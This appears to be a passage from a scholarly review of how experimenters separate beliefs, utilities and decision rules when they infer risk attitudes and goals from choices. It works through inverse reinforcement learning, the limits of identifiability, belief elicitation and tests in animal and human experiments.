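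In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured how much difference such expectations make by giving participants deliberate hints and recording how far their choices moved. In the weak version, the researchers said they expected people to choose more, or less, of something. In the strong version, they said participants would do them a favour by choosing more, or less, than they normally would. They used these hints in 11 standard tasks, including one in which people decide how much money to put into a risky investment.

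On average across the tasks, the gap between people given upward hints and people given downward hints was about 0.13 standard deviations for weak hints and about 0.6 for strong ones. If people were investing part of a dollar and the standard deviation of their investments was 30 cents, the gap would be about 4 cents for weak hints and about 18 cents for strong ones.

Few experimenters say outright what they hope to find, so the effect of ordinary cues is probably nearer to the smaller figure. This assumes that ordinary cues are no stronger than the deliberate hint, and that people who receive a hint try to follow it rather than defy it. The figures are also averages over tasks that include sharing money, trusting strangers and working for pay, so hints may affect choices about risk more or less than this. Demand effects of this size could explain a small difference between two groups who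 read the same odds under different instructions. They are unlikely to explain the choices of Ludvig and Spetch's students, who would have had to guess that the experimenters wanted them to be cautious when gains were printed and bold when the same gains were behind a door.

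## How much can be recovered from choices alone?

A subject may not believe the odds it is told, so researchers often infer the beliefs, goal and decision rule that would best explain its choices. But very different explanations can predict the same choices. An explanation is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, and many of the explanations in earlier sections are identifiable only under assumptions that the data cannot check.

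### Three subjects and one gamble

Suppose an experimenter offers a subject a choice between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble on the colour of a card. A red card pays 3, a black card pays 1, and half the cards are red. The subject takes the sure payoff.

Suppose a gamble pays 3 if a card is red and 1 if it is not, with equal chances. A subject with a square-root utility would take a sure 2 instead, because √2 is 1.414 and the gamble is worth only ½(√1 + √3) = 1.366. So would a pessimist who values payoffs linearly but puts the chance of a red card at 0.4, which makes the gamble worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. A subject who needs at least 2 and has no use for more would also take the sure 2, because the gamble falls short half the time.

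Repeating the choice a thousand times would not tell these subjects apart, but some new choices would.

| Choice | Square-root utility | Pessimist | Needs at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2, or 3 on red and 1 on black | Sure | Sure | Sure |
| Sure 1.7, or the same gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Sure 1.9, or the same gamble | Sure | Sure | Gamble |
| Sure 4, or 6 on red and 2 on black | Sure | Sure | Either |
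| Sure 11.9, or 13 on red and 11 on black | Gamble | Sure | Either |
| Sure 2, or 1 on red and 3 on black | Sure | Gamble | Sure |

Lowering the sure payoff to 1.9 identifies the subject with a target, but doubling every payoff does not separate the square-root subject from the pessimist. The square-root subject's certainty equivalent for the original gamble is 1.866 and the pessimist's is 1.8, and both double when the payoffs do. A sure payoff between 1.8 and 1.866 would separate these two subjects. But a slightly less pessimistic subject, who put the chance of red at 0.433, would have the same certainty equivalent as the square-root subject whatever number the payoffs were multiplied by.

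Adding 10 to the gamble's payoffs works better. A square-root curve is almost straight between 11 and 13, so the square-root subject's risk premium falls from 0.134 to 0.021, while the pessimist's stays at 0.2. But this test doesn't work for every curve. A subject with an exponential utility, −exp(−ax), has the same risk premium however much the experimenter adds, so an experimenter using this test would class it with the pessimist.

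Swapping the prizes avoids that problem. The pessimist thinks black is more likely, so it now values the gamble at 2.2 and takes it, while the other two have no reason to care which colour pays. But some subjects expect the worst whichever colour pays. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) describe an ambiguity-averse agent, which considers several sets of odds possible and values each option by the least favourable. If it thinks the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, it values the gamble at 1.8 both before and after the swap, so it keeps taking the sure 2, as the square-root subject does.

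There is also a more basic limit, which is that a subject's choices depend on the probability of each outcome multiplied by its utility, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. A subject might think that red and black are equally likely, but value each unit of payoff at 0.8 after a red card and 1.2 after a black one. Its choices would match the pessimist's in every row of the table, including the last. Such a subject would be very odd with playing cards, but if a gamble depends on whether the night turns out cold or mild, a seed may really be worth more in one case than in the other.

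If utility doesn't depend on such circumstances, experimenters can separate it from beliefs. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a procedure for subjects who maximise expected utility. The experimenter first offers options whose value does not depend on the uncertain event, including mixtures of the best and worst outcomes in fixed proportions. Choices among these reveal the utility function, apart from its zero and unit. The experimenter then asks the subject to choose between an uncertain option and each of a series of these mixtures. The mixture at which the subject switches has the same expected utility as the uncertain option, so the experimenter can use the known utilities to calculate the subject's beliefs. The paper proves that choices between pairs of options are enough to determine both utility and beliefs.

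### Many goals, one behaviour

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to work out what a person is trying to do. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation (or state). It then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function.

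Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. They suggested picking the reward function that most separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose one reward function, but it gives no reason to think that the subject has that goal.

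Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of the reward function remains undetermined when a subject usually takes the better action but sometimes a worse one, with probabilities that depend on the difference in value. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains nk numbers, but the choice probabilities provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers because they must add up to 1 in each state. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

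Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor, which reduces the value of rewards that come later. For any function h of the state, the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

produces exactly the same behaviour as r, where the sum runs over the possible next states.

Such goals can differ a lot. For example, suppose a bird can eat berries in a bush or fly to a feeder, and each action takes a minute. Let γ be 0.9, and let h be 10 at the feeder and 0 in the bush.

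| Action | Bird that likes being at the feeder | Bird that likes arriving |
|---|---|---|
| In the bush, eat berries | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In the bush, fly to the feeder | 0 | 9 |
| At the feeder, stay | 1 | 0 |
| At the feeder, fly to the bush | 1 | −9 |

Both birds fly to the feeder and stay there. Starting from the bush, this is worth 9 to each bird, compared with 6 for eating berries for ever. If their choices are noisy, they even make the same mistakes equally often.

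Now suppose a larger bird starts chasing visitors back to the bush after one minute at the feeder. For the bird that likes being at the feeder, a round trip now brings 1 unit in two minutes. It does better with the berries, so it stays in the bush. The bird that likes arriving collects 9 units on every trip, so it keeps flying back. A researcher who had watched the birds only in the first environment could not have predicted this difference.

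When every choice leaves the subject in the same state, as in many risk experiments, h changes all rewards by the same amount, so the options keep their ranking whatever h is. But each seed a small bird eats changes its reserves, so its behaviour alone may not show how much it values the seed itself and how much it values starting the next choice with higher reserves.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method of estimation can choose between two reward functions of this kind, because both give the data exactly the same distribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with a continuous range of states and actions. It also notes that behaviour gives no information about the rewards in situations that the subject never encounters.

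### What another environment adds

The larger bird at the feeder also shows how to reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that observing how subjects with the same reward function behave in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify that function, apart from an added constant. The two environments in the example meet their condition. Observing behaviour under two different discount factors can also be enough.

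The theorem requires the observer to know how actions lead to outcomes, how much the subject discounts the future and how noisy its choices are. In practice, the environments also have to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues point out that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured choice probabilities become large errors in the inferred reward.

Economists have worked on the same problem, mostly under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields. Economists often solve the problem by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known, which leaves as many unknown rewards as there are choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed values are wrong, the model will still fit the observed choices perfectly but may mispredict what happens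 in new conditions.

A good fit doesn't show that an analyst has found the subject's goals, because the analyst can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the subject takes it. If a bird visits the safe source 70% of the time, the safe source gets a reward of log 0.7 (−0.36) and the risky one gets log 0.3 (−1.20). These rewards reproduce the bird's behaviour exactly, whatever it wants.

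Economists also commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. In a risk experiment, this means assuming that the subject shares the experimenter's beliefs. That assumption rules out the pessimist with the cards, so any caution that comes from false beliefs will show up as a curved utility function.

An analyst can also do the reverse, taking the goal as known and inferring the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gains 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With this assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could use the direction of the serves to infer how players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

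*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses the same approach to recover people's beliefs from choices between two answers. In its model, the reward for a correct answer and the noise in people's choices appear only as a ratio, so two people will make the same choices if one cares twice as much as the other about being right but is also twice as noisy. Once the paper assumes that the reward is known, it can estimate the noise and the beliefs.

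A method can sometimes recover a person's goal even when her beliefs are mistaken. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same place but had different false ideas about how it could get there. They disagreed when they compared parts of possible routes, yet the method recovered the same goal from both. It could do so because it assumed that each person judged part of a route by the reward along it plus the value she expected, given her beliefs, from where it ended.

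### When the decision rule is also unknown

All these results assume that subjects tend to take the option they consider better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a subject by its reward function and its planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour, including any biases and errors. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

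A bird that always takes the safe source might therefore want nothing and follow a fixed routine, want only to do exactly what it does, or want to do anything else and always fail. More plausible explanations also have an opposite. If the data fit a bird that wants seeds and chooses fairly well, they also fit a bird that hates seeds and chooses fairly badly by its own standards. Testing the bird in a second environment doesn't separate these two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment.

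#### Would a simpler explanation be better?

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short additional program can run any explanation's planner on its reward function to produce the behaviour, so the behaviour can't take much longer to describe than the explanation does. Given the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to build one of the contrived explanations, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the subject does and 0 to everything else. The contrived explanations are therefore among the simplest available. The explanation that the bird hates seeds is about as simple as the explanation that it wants them, because the program needs only two extra minus signs.

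Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the contrived ones. It has to specify each bias exactly, including how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They call this part a conjecture, and one of their reasons for it is that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate goals from biases.

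Their argument has some weak points. A program's length depends on the programming language, and they concede that in some languages the reasonable explanation would be the shortest, so they have to limit the claim to "reasonable" languages. The conjecture could also be wrong. If the shortest way to generate a bird's behaviour is to calculate how a slightly clumsy seed-seeker would act, then the shortest program for the bird that wants nothing will include that calculation. A researcher could find the seed-seeker inside it, but this would not show why the seeds, rather than their absence, should count as the goal.

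People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few of them might be enough to infer the rest from data.

Experimenters who study risk already make such assumptions. Smith's nonsatiation, the condition that people prefer more money to less, rules out the subject that hates money. Biologists can appeal to natural selection, since a junco that hated seeds would leave few descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar approach for people and object that human goals differ from what evolution selects for, but this objection is weaker for a small bird that has to survive a cold night. Assumptions like these rule out the most extreme alternatives, but not the square-root subject, the pessimist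 or the subject with a target, because all three prefer more to less, at least up to the target.

Other methods assume more about the decision rule. Some that Armstrong and Mindermann review estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. Another learns the decision rule from tasks with known goals, or starts by assuming it is close to rational choice with some noise. Treating all errors as noise is risky, because a subject that keeps making the same mistake will appear to want the result.

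### Watching a subject that is still learning

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch estimate a policy by counting how often the subject takes each action in each state over a long period. This works once the subject's behaviour has settled. But if a bird visits the risky source on 60% of its early choices and 20% of its later ones, the average of 40% describes neither period. An analyst using that average would report a mild dislike of risk, even though the bird may have explored at first and then had bad luck.

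Rawat and Rust explain that to model such a subject properly, the analyst has to treat its beliefs as part of the state and update them after each outcome. For a learner who counts large and small payoffs, the beliefs are those counts. A bird with two uncertain sources could have any of 1,001 combinations of counts within its first ten visits, and any of 135,751 within its first 40. Such models therefore become hard to compute, and the bird will never experience most of the states.

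The advantage is that each outcome changes the subject's beliefs but presumably not its utility. Daunizeau and colleagues use this in the method mentioned earlier. For each candidate prior, the analyst works out what the subject would have believed on every trial, given the outcomes it had seen. The response model then turns those beliefs into a probability for each choice. The analyst gives most weight to the priors and goals that make the actual choices most probable. Daunizeau and colleagues call such models meta-Bayesian because the analyst applies Bayes' rule to a subject who is also applying it.

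Suppose two subjects with uniform priors have seen 3 red cards in 8 draws. Both put the chance of red at 4/10 and prefer the sure 2. The experimenter then shows them a run of red cards. A subject with linear utility gambles after three, when its estimate reaches 7/13, or 0.54. A subject with square-root utility needs an estimate above 0.566, so it gambles only after four.

The timing of the switch therefore separates these two subjects, but a different prior can again hide the difference. If the square-root subject had started with two imagined red cards and one black, instead of one of each, it would also gamble after three. More evidence would help because it weakens the influence of the prior. After a long series with equal numbers of red and black cards, the linear subject will be close to indifferent whatever it believed at first, while the square-root subject will still prefer the sure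 2.

This way of separating beliefs from utility works only if the analyst knows what the subject has seen, including anything before the experiment that affects its prior, and the subject updates its beliefs as the model assumes. If the subject forgets old outcomes, it may remain uncertain however long the training lasts, and the analyst may mistake that uncertainty for a preference for safety.

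The analyst also has to know whether the subject is choosing in order to learn. An analyst who assumes that each choice is made for its immediate payoff will mistake exploration for risk seeking. Allowing for exploration requires knowing how many choices the subject expects to make. The experimenter may have fixed the actual number, but the subject may not know it.

### Three ways to fit the same data

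Most researchers who study learning and risk compare a few models rather than considering every possible goal. They fit each model by finding the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. These models commonly include a curved utility function, unequal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices, and each of these can account for choices that another produced.

Unequal learning rates can look like a false belief. A bird that learns at a rate of 0.10 from good surprises and 0.15 from bad ones will settle on a value of 1.8 for the card gamble, as the pessimist did. More generally, a good outcome with a true probability of p has the same effect on the settled value as one with a probability of

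pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

has on a learner with equal rates. For this bird, a true probability of 0.5 acts like 0.4, and a true probability of 0.9 acts like 0.86. Shen and colleagues make the same point about their wider family of models: a function applied to prediction errors changes the effect of both payoffs and probabilities.

Once learning is complete, no gamble can distinguish ordinary utility theory from the member of that family that applies an exponential function to prediction errors. The formula that Shen and colleagues give for its settled value is the same as the certainty equivalent of a subject who knows the true odds and has an exponential utility for payoffs. Only choices made during learning could distinguish the two.

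A habit of repeating choices can look like unequal learning rates. Suppose two options each pay 1 or 0, and a subject initially values both at 0.5. It learns at a rate of 0.3 from both good and bad surprises, but also tends to repeat its last choice. The probability that it repeats is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is 0.3 for the habit plus three times the difference in value. After a win, the subject values the chosen option at 0.65 and repeats its choice 68% of the time. After a loss, it values the option at 0.35 and repeats its choice 46% of the time.

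A subject with no such habit would behave the same way if it learned at a rate of 0.5 from good surprises and 0.1 from bad ones. An analyst whose model left out repetition could therefore conclude that the first subject learns five times faster from good surprises, and expect it to like risky options. This is some reason for caution about studies in which people seemed to learn more from good surprises, unless the researchers allowed for repetition.

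The two subjects do differ over longer sequences. After a win followed by a loss on the same option, the subject with the habit would choose it again 54% of the time, and the subject with unequal rates 63%. But if this sequence were the only evidence, an experimenter would need to see it about 250 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

One solution is to estimate preferences and the decision rule together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing games. It estimates their preferences alongside a tendency to repeat choices, occasional random lapses, and how often they plan to the end of the game or only one step ahead. Joint estimation lets an analyst see how uncertainty about the decision rule affects the estimated preferences, but it covers only the habits the analyst thought to include.

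### Testing the method on simulated subjects

Before collecting any data, researchers can find out how badly they would confuse one explanation with another. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend two checks that use simulated subjects. For parameter recovery, the researcher simulates choices with known parameters, fits the same model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. For model recovery, the researcher simulates choices from each model, fits all the models to each set, and counts how often the best-scoring model is the one that generated the choices.

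Model recovery also shows how far to trust a winning model. Suppose the model with unequal learning rates wins in 90% of simulations of subjects with unequal rates, but also in 30% of simulations of subjects with a habit. If both kinds of subject are equally common, a subject for whom this model wins has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% chance of having unequal rates. If only one subject in ten has unequal rates and the rest have a habit, the chance is 25%.

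A poor model can also win a comparison if the others are worse. In *The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue that researchers should also simulate the winning model and check whether it reproduces the behaviour they set out to explain. For example, if half of real subjects abandon a risky option after one bad result but simulated subjects hardly ever do, the model is wrong even if it fits better than any rival.

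These checks can reveal a problem that identifiability theorems miss. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated subjects choosing between uncertain options, then fitted a model to the choices to recover the subjects' beliefs, their utilities, and how reliably they took the option with the higher expected utility. The model recovered the reliability well but gave little information about beliefs and utilities, because many combinations of the two explained the choices almost equally well.

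Helzner then added choices with stated odds, which in principle identify the utilities, much as in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*. But when he kept the total number of choices the same, adding these reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. A parameter can be identifiable but almost impossible to estimate from a realistic amount of data. Lotteries designed to be more informative might reduce the uncertainty further, but Helzner leaves that for later work.

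He also found that one popular check, simulation-based calibration, did not reveal the problem. The researcher draws parameters from the prior, simulates choices, fits the model, and checks that the true values fall inside the estimated ranges as often as they should. An analysis that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass. Helzner's models also passed when he checked each parameter separately, even though the data gave little information about beliefs and utilities together.

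Simulated subjects of this kind are also limited because they follow one of the researcher's own models. Artificial agents that acquire a risk attitude through training could provide a harder test. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to avoid risk, to seek it, or to react to missing information, without writing any of these attitudes into the decision rule. To make an agent seek risk, for example, they predicted its plans and adjusted the environment to make those plans more likely to succeed. A researcher could give such agents the card gambles, fit the usual models, and see whether the estimates matched the attitudes the agents were trained to have.

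Even then, the researcher would know how the agent came to behave as it does, but not necessarily which explanation is right. An agent that gambles because it has always had help with its gambles may have acquired a taste for variable payoffs. It may just as well expect to be lucky, which would make it the opposite of the pessimist with the cards.

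## Which changes to an experiment reveal the subject's frame?

When two explanations fit the same choices, an experimenter can look for a change that would affect those choices under only one explanation. A bird that avoids the risky source because of a few unlucky visits should return to it after better evidence, while a bird that dislikes variable amounts should keep avoiding it. Each check makes its own assumptions about the subject, and gives the wrong answer if those assumptions are false.

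### Asking people what they believe

With people, an experimenter can measure beliefs separately from preferences by asking how likely the risky option is to pay. If a person takes the safe option and answers 30% when the true chance is 50%, a false belief may explain her caution. If she answers 50%, she probably has another reason.

Economists usually pay people for accurate answers, but in a risk experiment the payment can distort the beliefs people report. Suppose a quadratic scoring rule pays a person who reports a probability q $8 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the event happens and $8 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't. A risk-neutral person who thinks the chance is 80% earns most on average by reporting 80%. A person with the same belief and a square-root utility does best by reporting about 74%, which brings the two possible payments closer together. To recover her belief, the experimenter would need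 to know her attitude to risk, which is what the belief was meant to help measure.

The binarized scoring rule avoids this circularity by using the same two formulas to set her chance of winning a single $8 prize. Only two payments are possible, so the curvature of her utility function no longer matters, and an honest report gives her the best overall chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022) tested whether people respond as the theory predicts. Students were told the probability that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and were asked to report it back.

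When the students could see how each report would affect their chances, many gave a different number, usually closer to 50%. *Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, put the error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins the prize 96% of the time after red and 36% of the time after blue. Reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points after red and raises it by 15 after blue, which looks attractive to anyone who forgets how rarely blue comes up. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%.

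Students who did not see these numbers gave far fewer false reports, and their errors were not biased towards the middle. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition with and without the numbers. Without them, men reported more confidence than women, which helped explain why more men entered a tournament. This gap disappeared when participants saw the numbers.

In a risk experiment, the same distortion would hide false beliefs. A person who thinks a 50-50 gamble pays 30% of the time might report 40%, and the experimenter would attribute too much of her caution to a dislike of risk. It seems safer to tell people that honest answers serve them best and leave out the payment figures, or to ask without paying for accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon) found that two methods that pay for accuracy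 took significantly more mental effort than unpaid questions.

### Learned odds against stated odds

People may not act on the beliefs they report, so another method infers the belief from a further set of choices. The subject learns about an option from its outcomes, then chooses between that option and one that offers the same prize with a stated probability. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of zero and the prize has a utility of u. If the subject believes the learned option pays with probability p, that option is worth p × u to it, and an option with a stated probability of q is worth q × u. The subject is therefore indifferent when q equals p, whatever the shape of its utility function.

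The experimenter also withholds the outcomes of these test choices, so the subject has no reason to choose an option just to learn what it yields.

Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014), in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, used this method on 51 people. Each person saw 60 abstract patterns, each followed by a full or an empty treasure chest. Every pattern had its own fixed probability of a full chest, which the researchers drew at random and kept secret. After seeing a pattern about four times, the person chose once between it and a blue square with a stated chance of a reward. People learned only their final score.

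The researchers then estimated the prior that best explained each person's choices, using the same Beta distribution as Field and Bonsall. The average prior for the chance of a reward was 0.42. People who scored above average on an optimism questionnaire had an average prior of 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

If the prior has the same weight as two observed outcomes (a number chosen here for illustration), the gap between 0.47 and 0.33 should shrink to about 0.05 after four views and 0.02 after ten. In a second experiment, 51 new people saw each pattern about ten times, and the link with optimism disappeared. They also saw the patterns one at a time instead of mixed together, which made them easier to remember. But in the first experiment too, optimists and pessimists differed significantly only over patterns they had seen fewer than four times.

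The second experiment rules out a lasting fondness for the patterns, as Stankevicius and colleagues note, but not a dislike of unknown odds, which would also fade as people saw more outcomes. The pessimists may have had ordinary beliefs and avoided patterns they knew little about. When the researchers replaced rewards with losses, optimism made no difference. A general dislike of unknown odds should have affected those choices too, but so should a generally gloomy view of the future. The incentives were also weak, since most people in the first experiment received only a place in a draw for a £20 voucher, and the others received a flat £6.

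The method assumes that people treat learned and stated odds alike once they have a number for each. FitzGerald, Seymour and colleagues (2010), in *Differentiable Neural Substrates for Learned and Described Value and Risk*, tested 17 people who had learned three cues thoroughly. A cue that paid 10% of the time was worth as much to them as a stated chance of 23%. For cues that paid 50% and 90% of the time, the matching stated chances were 54% and 91%. People had seen the same number of outcomes for each cue, so differences in sampling are unlikely to explain the error at 10%. The error was small at even odds, which most risk experiments use.

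Later experiments found a more general problem. In *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture*, Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri (2025) had three groups of 100 people learn the odds of eight symbols, showing them the results of both options each time. People then chose between a symbol and a pie chart that stated its own odds, or between two symbols. The researchers plotted each symbol's apparent value against its true odds. A slope of 1 would mean that people fully used what they had learned, and a slope of 0 that they ignored it. The slope was significantly lower when people compared symbols with pie charts than when they compared symbols with one another.

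Pioger and colleagues suspect that people neglect learned values because retrieving them from memory takes effort. *Experiential values are underweighted in decisions involving symbolic options* reports nine earlier experiments that found the same neglect, and *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* describes checks that it did not come from poor learning, forgetting or weak incentives. Like the pull towards 50% in reported beliefs, neglect can make the error in a false belief look smaller than it is. If the line has a slope of one half and passes through 50%, someone who believes that a gamble pays 30% of the time will seem to believe 40%.

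People may also like or dislike an option because its odds are learned rather than stated. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* reports that people trying to win points preferred learned options to stated ones with the same odds, while people trying to limit losses avoided the learned options. The experimenter can allow for such preferences by testing a comparison group that has seen a long, balanced series of outcomes. If that group is indifferent between the learned gamble and a stated 54% chance, a subject who is indifferent at 40% rates the gamble lower than the group does.

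### Giving every subject the same evidence

An experimenter can also try to remove false beliefs instead of measuring them, by using forced trials, giving a balanced series of payoffs, or showing forgone payoffs. All three methods should increase risky choices if bad luck or the hot stove effect made the subject cautious, but not if the subject knows the odds and dislikes variance.

Forced trials at the start of an experiment equalise only what subjects know at that point. In *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans*, people with and without a movement disorder chose between a certain 5 cents and a cue that paid 10 cents or nothing. They were more likely to choose the risky cue again if it had just paid 10 cents, and this effect did not fade significantly during the task. Two people with identical training may therefore hold different beliefs after a few free choices. To prevent this,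 the experimenter can mix forced trials with the free ones, or withhold outcomes after training.

A balanced series can also mislead the subject. If exactly 8 of 16 payoffs are large and the subject has seen all 8 after 12 trials, the last four must be small. A subject that notices such patterns may learn to expect its luck to change, which is a mistake once chance decides the payoffs.

Showing subjects forgone payoffs can change their choices for reasons unrelated to learning. Earlier experiments found that people who knew the odds gambled more when they expected to see results, apparently to avoid regret. The experimenter can separate this effect from learning by showing forgone payoffs during training and no results during the test. Any increase in risky choices must then come from what the subject learned.

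If risky choices do not increase, there may have been little bias to remove. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* simulated learners choosing between a certain payoff of 1 and a variable one that averaged 1.5. Whether they came to avoid the better option depended on how they learned. An experimenter should therefore simulate how large a change to expect before running the check, much as in model recovery. None of this evidence would correct a subject with unequal learning rates.

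### Making information worthless

A subject that takes the risky option to learn about it should stop when the information has no further use. The experimenter can test this by announcing that the next choice is the last and comparing it with choices made when more will follow. The comparison is fair only if subjects know equally much in both conditions, as in the horizon task. Otherwise, a late choice also reflects more experience than an early one.

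Another way is to show the subject, after every choice, what both options paid. In the earlier example with two choices left, a subject that has to try the unknown option to learn about it will do so even when the known option pays up to 5/9. If it will see the unknown option's payoff either way, it should choose the known option whenever that option pays more than 1/2.

Showing both payoffs reduces risky choices by weakening information seeking and increases them by weakening the hot stove effect, so the total may hardly change. The timing of the choices helps to distinguish the two effects. In the earlier example of an optimal learner with ten choices, every learner takes the unknown option first, but only 24.6% take it on the tenth choice. If these learners saw every payoff and chose at random when indifferent, half would take the unknown option on the first choice and half on the tenth.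 Showing the forgone payoffs would therefore reduce risky choices early on and increase them later.

A shorter horizon can also affect a subject that is trying to reach a target. A bird that needs six more seeds can get them from two visits to the safe source, which always gives three, but with only one visit left it has to gamble. This bird would therefore take more risks on its last choice, whereas an information seeker would take fewer.

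Some subjects, like the starlings, also want information they cannot use. Showing the results of both options at the same moment, whatever the subject chooses, would remove that motive. A short horizon would not, because the subject would still want to know how its final choice turned out.

Setting a horizon for an animal is harder. The experimenter might train it with a light that always marks the last trial of the day, but would then have to show that the animal had learned what the light meant.

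### Changing the goal after identical training

To test whether a subject is pursuing a goal other than a high average payoff, the experimenter changes a condition that affects that goal and leaves the payoffs and odds alone. For example, the experimenter would change the number of seeds needed by a bird trying to survive the night, the delays for a subject that cares about food per minute, or whether gains add up or multiply for a person who cares about growth.

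Comparing risk taking under two different goals has an advantage over measuring it once, because the experimenter doesn't need to know exactly what the subjects believe. Suppose a subject's leaning towards the risky option is the sum of g, which comes from its goal, and e, which comes from a mistaken belief. If subjects receive identical training before the goal changes, their leanings under the two goals are g₁ + e and g₂ + e. The difference is g₁ − g₂, so the shared error cancels.

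So the error that Field and Bonsall calculated for the juncos could not explain why the birds' risky choices rose from 37% in the warm to 60% in the cold. But an error that cancels out of the change in a subject's leaning does not always cancel out of the change in its percentage of risky choices.

Under the logistic choice rule in the models described earlier, an error large enough to raise the 37% to 92% would raise the 60% only to 97%. The difference would shrink from 23 points to 5, so the experimenter might miss it.

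The error also doesn't cancel if the new condition affects learning. A cold, hungry bird might pay more attention to a full dish than a warm bird does, or remember it as better. Birds that have their forced trials at different temperatures may therefore begin the test with different beliefs, even if they saw identical outcomes. It would be better to train all the birds at one temperature and change it just before the test.

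Free choices bring back the same problem, because birds that visit the variable station more often in the cold also learn more about it, and their beliefs come to differ from those of the warm birds. The first few free choices are therefore the cleanest evidence. If chance rather than the experimenter decides the training outcomes, the errors differ from bird to bird and cancel only on average, across large groups assigned at random.

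The same false belief can matter more under one goal than another. Suppose a bird with ten visits left thinks the risky source pays 40% of the time when it actually pays 50%. This error lowers the bird's estimated chance of surviving on that source by 25.6 percentage points if it needs 30 seeds, and by 21.1 points if it needs 36. The 4.5-point difference is small compared with the effect of the goal itself, but it would matter in an experiment looking for a subtle change.

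Changing the currency can also change other parts of the experiment. Longer waits mean fewer choices per session, and compounding widens the range of final payments. If the subject's choices don't change, the experimenter may have moved the wrong threshold, or moved the right one too little.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory from the 1960s onwards, proposed a general way to find out what a subject is trying to achieve. In his theory, behaviour keeps certain perceived quantities, which he called controlled variables, close to preferred levels, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

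*To Mix or Not To Mix?* sets out the steps of his test. The experimenter guesses which quantity the subject is controlling, disturbs it, and watches what the subject does. If the subject's actions remove the effect of the disturbance, the guess gains support. If they do not, the experimenter drops the guess and tries another.

Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, give the example of a rat that presses a lever for food. When the experimenter requires more presses for each pellet, the rat presses faster and keeps receiving food at about the same rate. Suppose it gets two pellets a minute at five presses each. If the requirement doubles to ten presses, a rat that controls its food supply will go from 10 presses a minute to 20, while a rat that works at a steady pace will stay at 10 and get one pellet a minute.

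Onlookers can easily miss the controlled variable. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) studied a demonstration in which two people held pens in the opposite loops of two rubber bands knotted together. One person moved their pen around a whiteboard while the other tried to keep the knot over a dot. The second person had to make movements roughly equal and opposite to the first person's, which left a complicated drawing on the board. Of 102 people who watched a video of this, none worked out what the second person was doing, and some thought the goal was to draw two boxing kangaroos.

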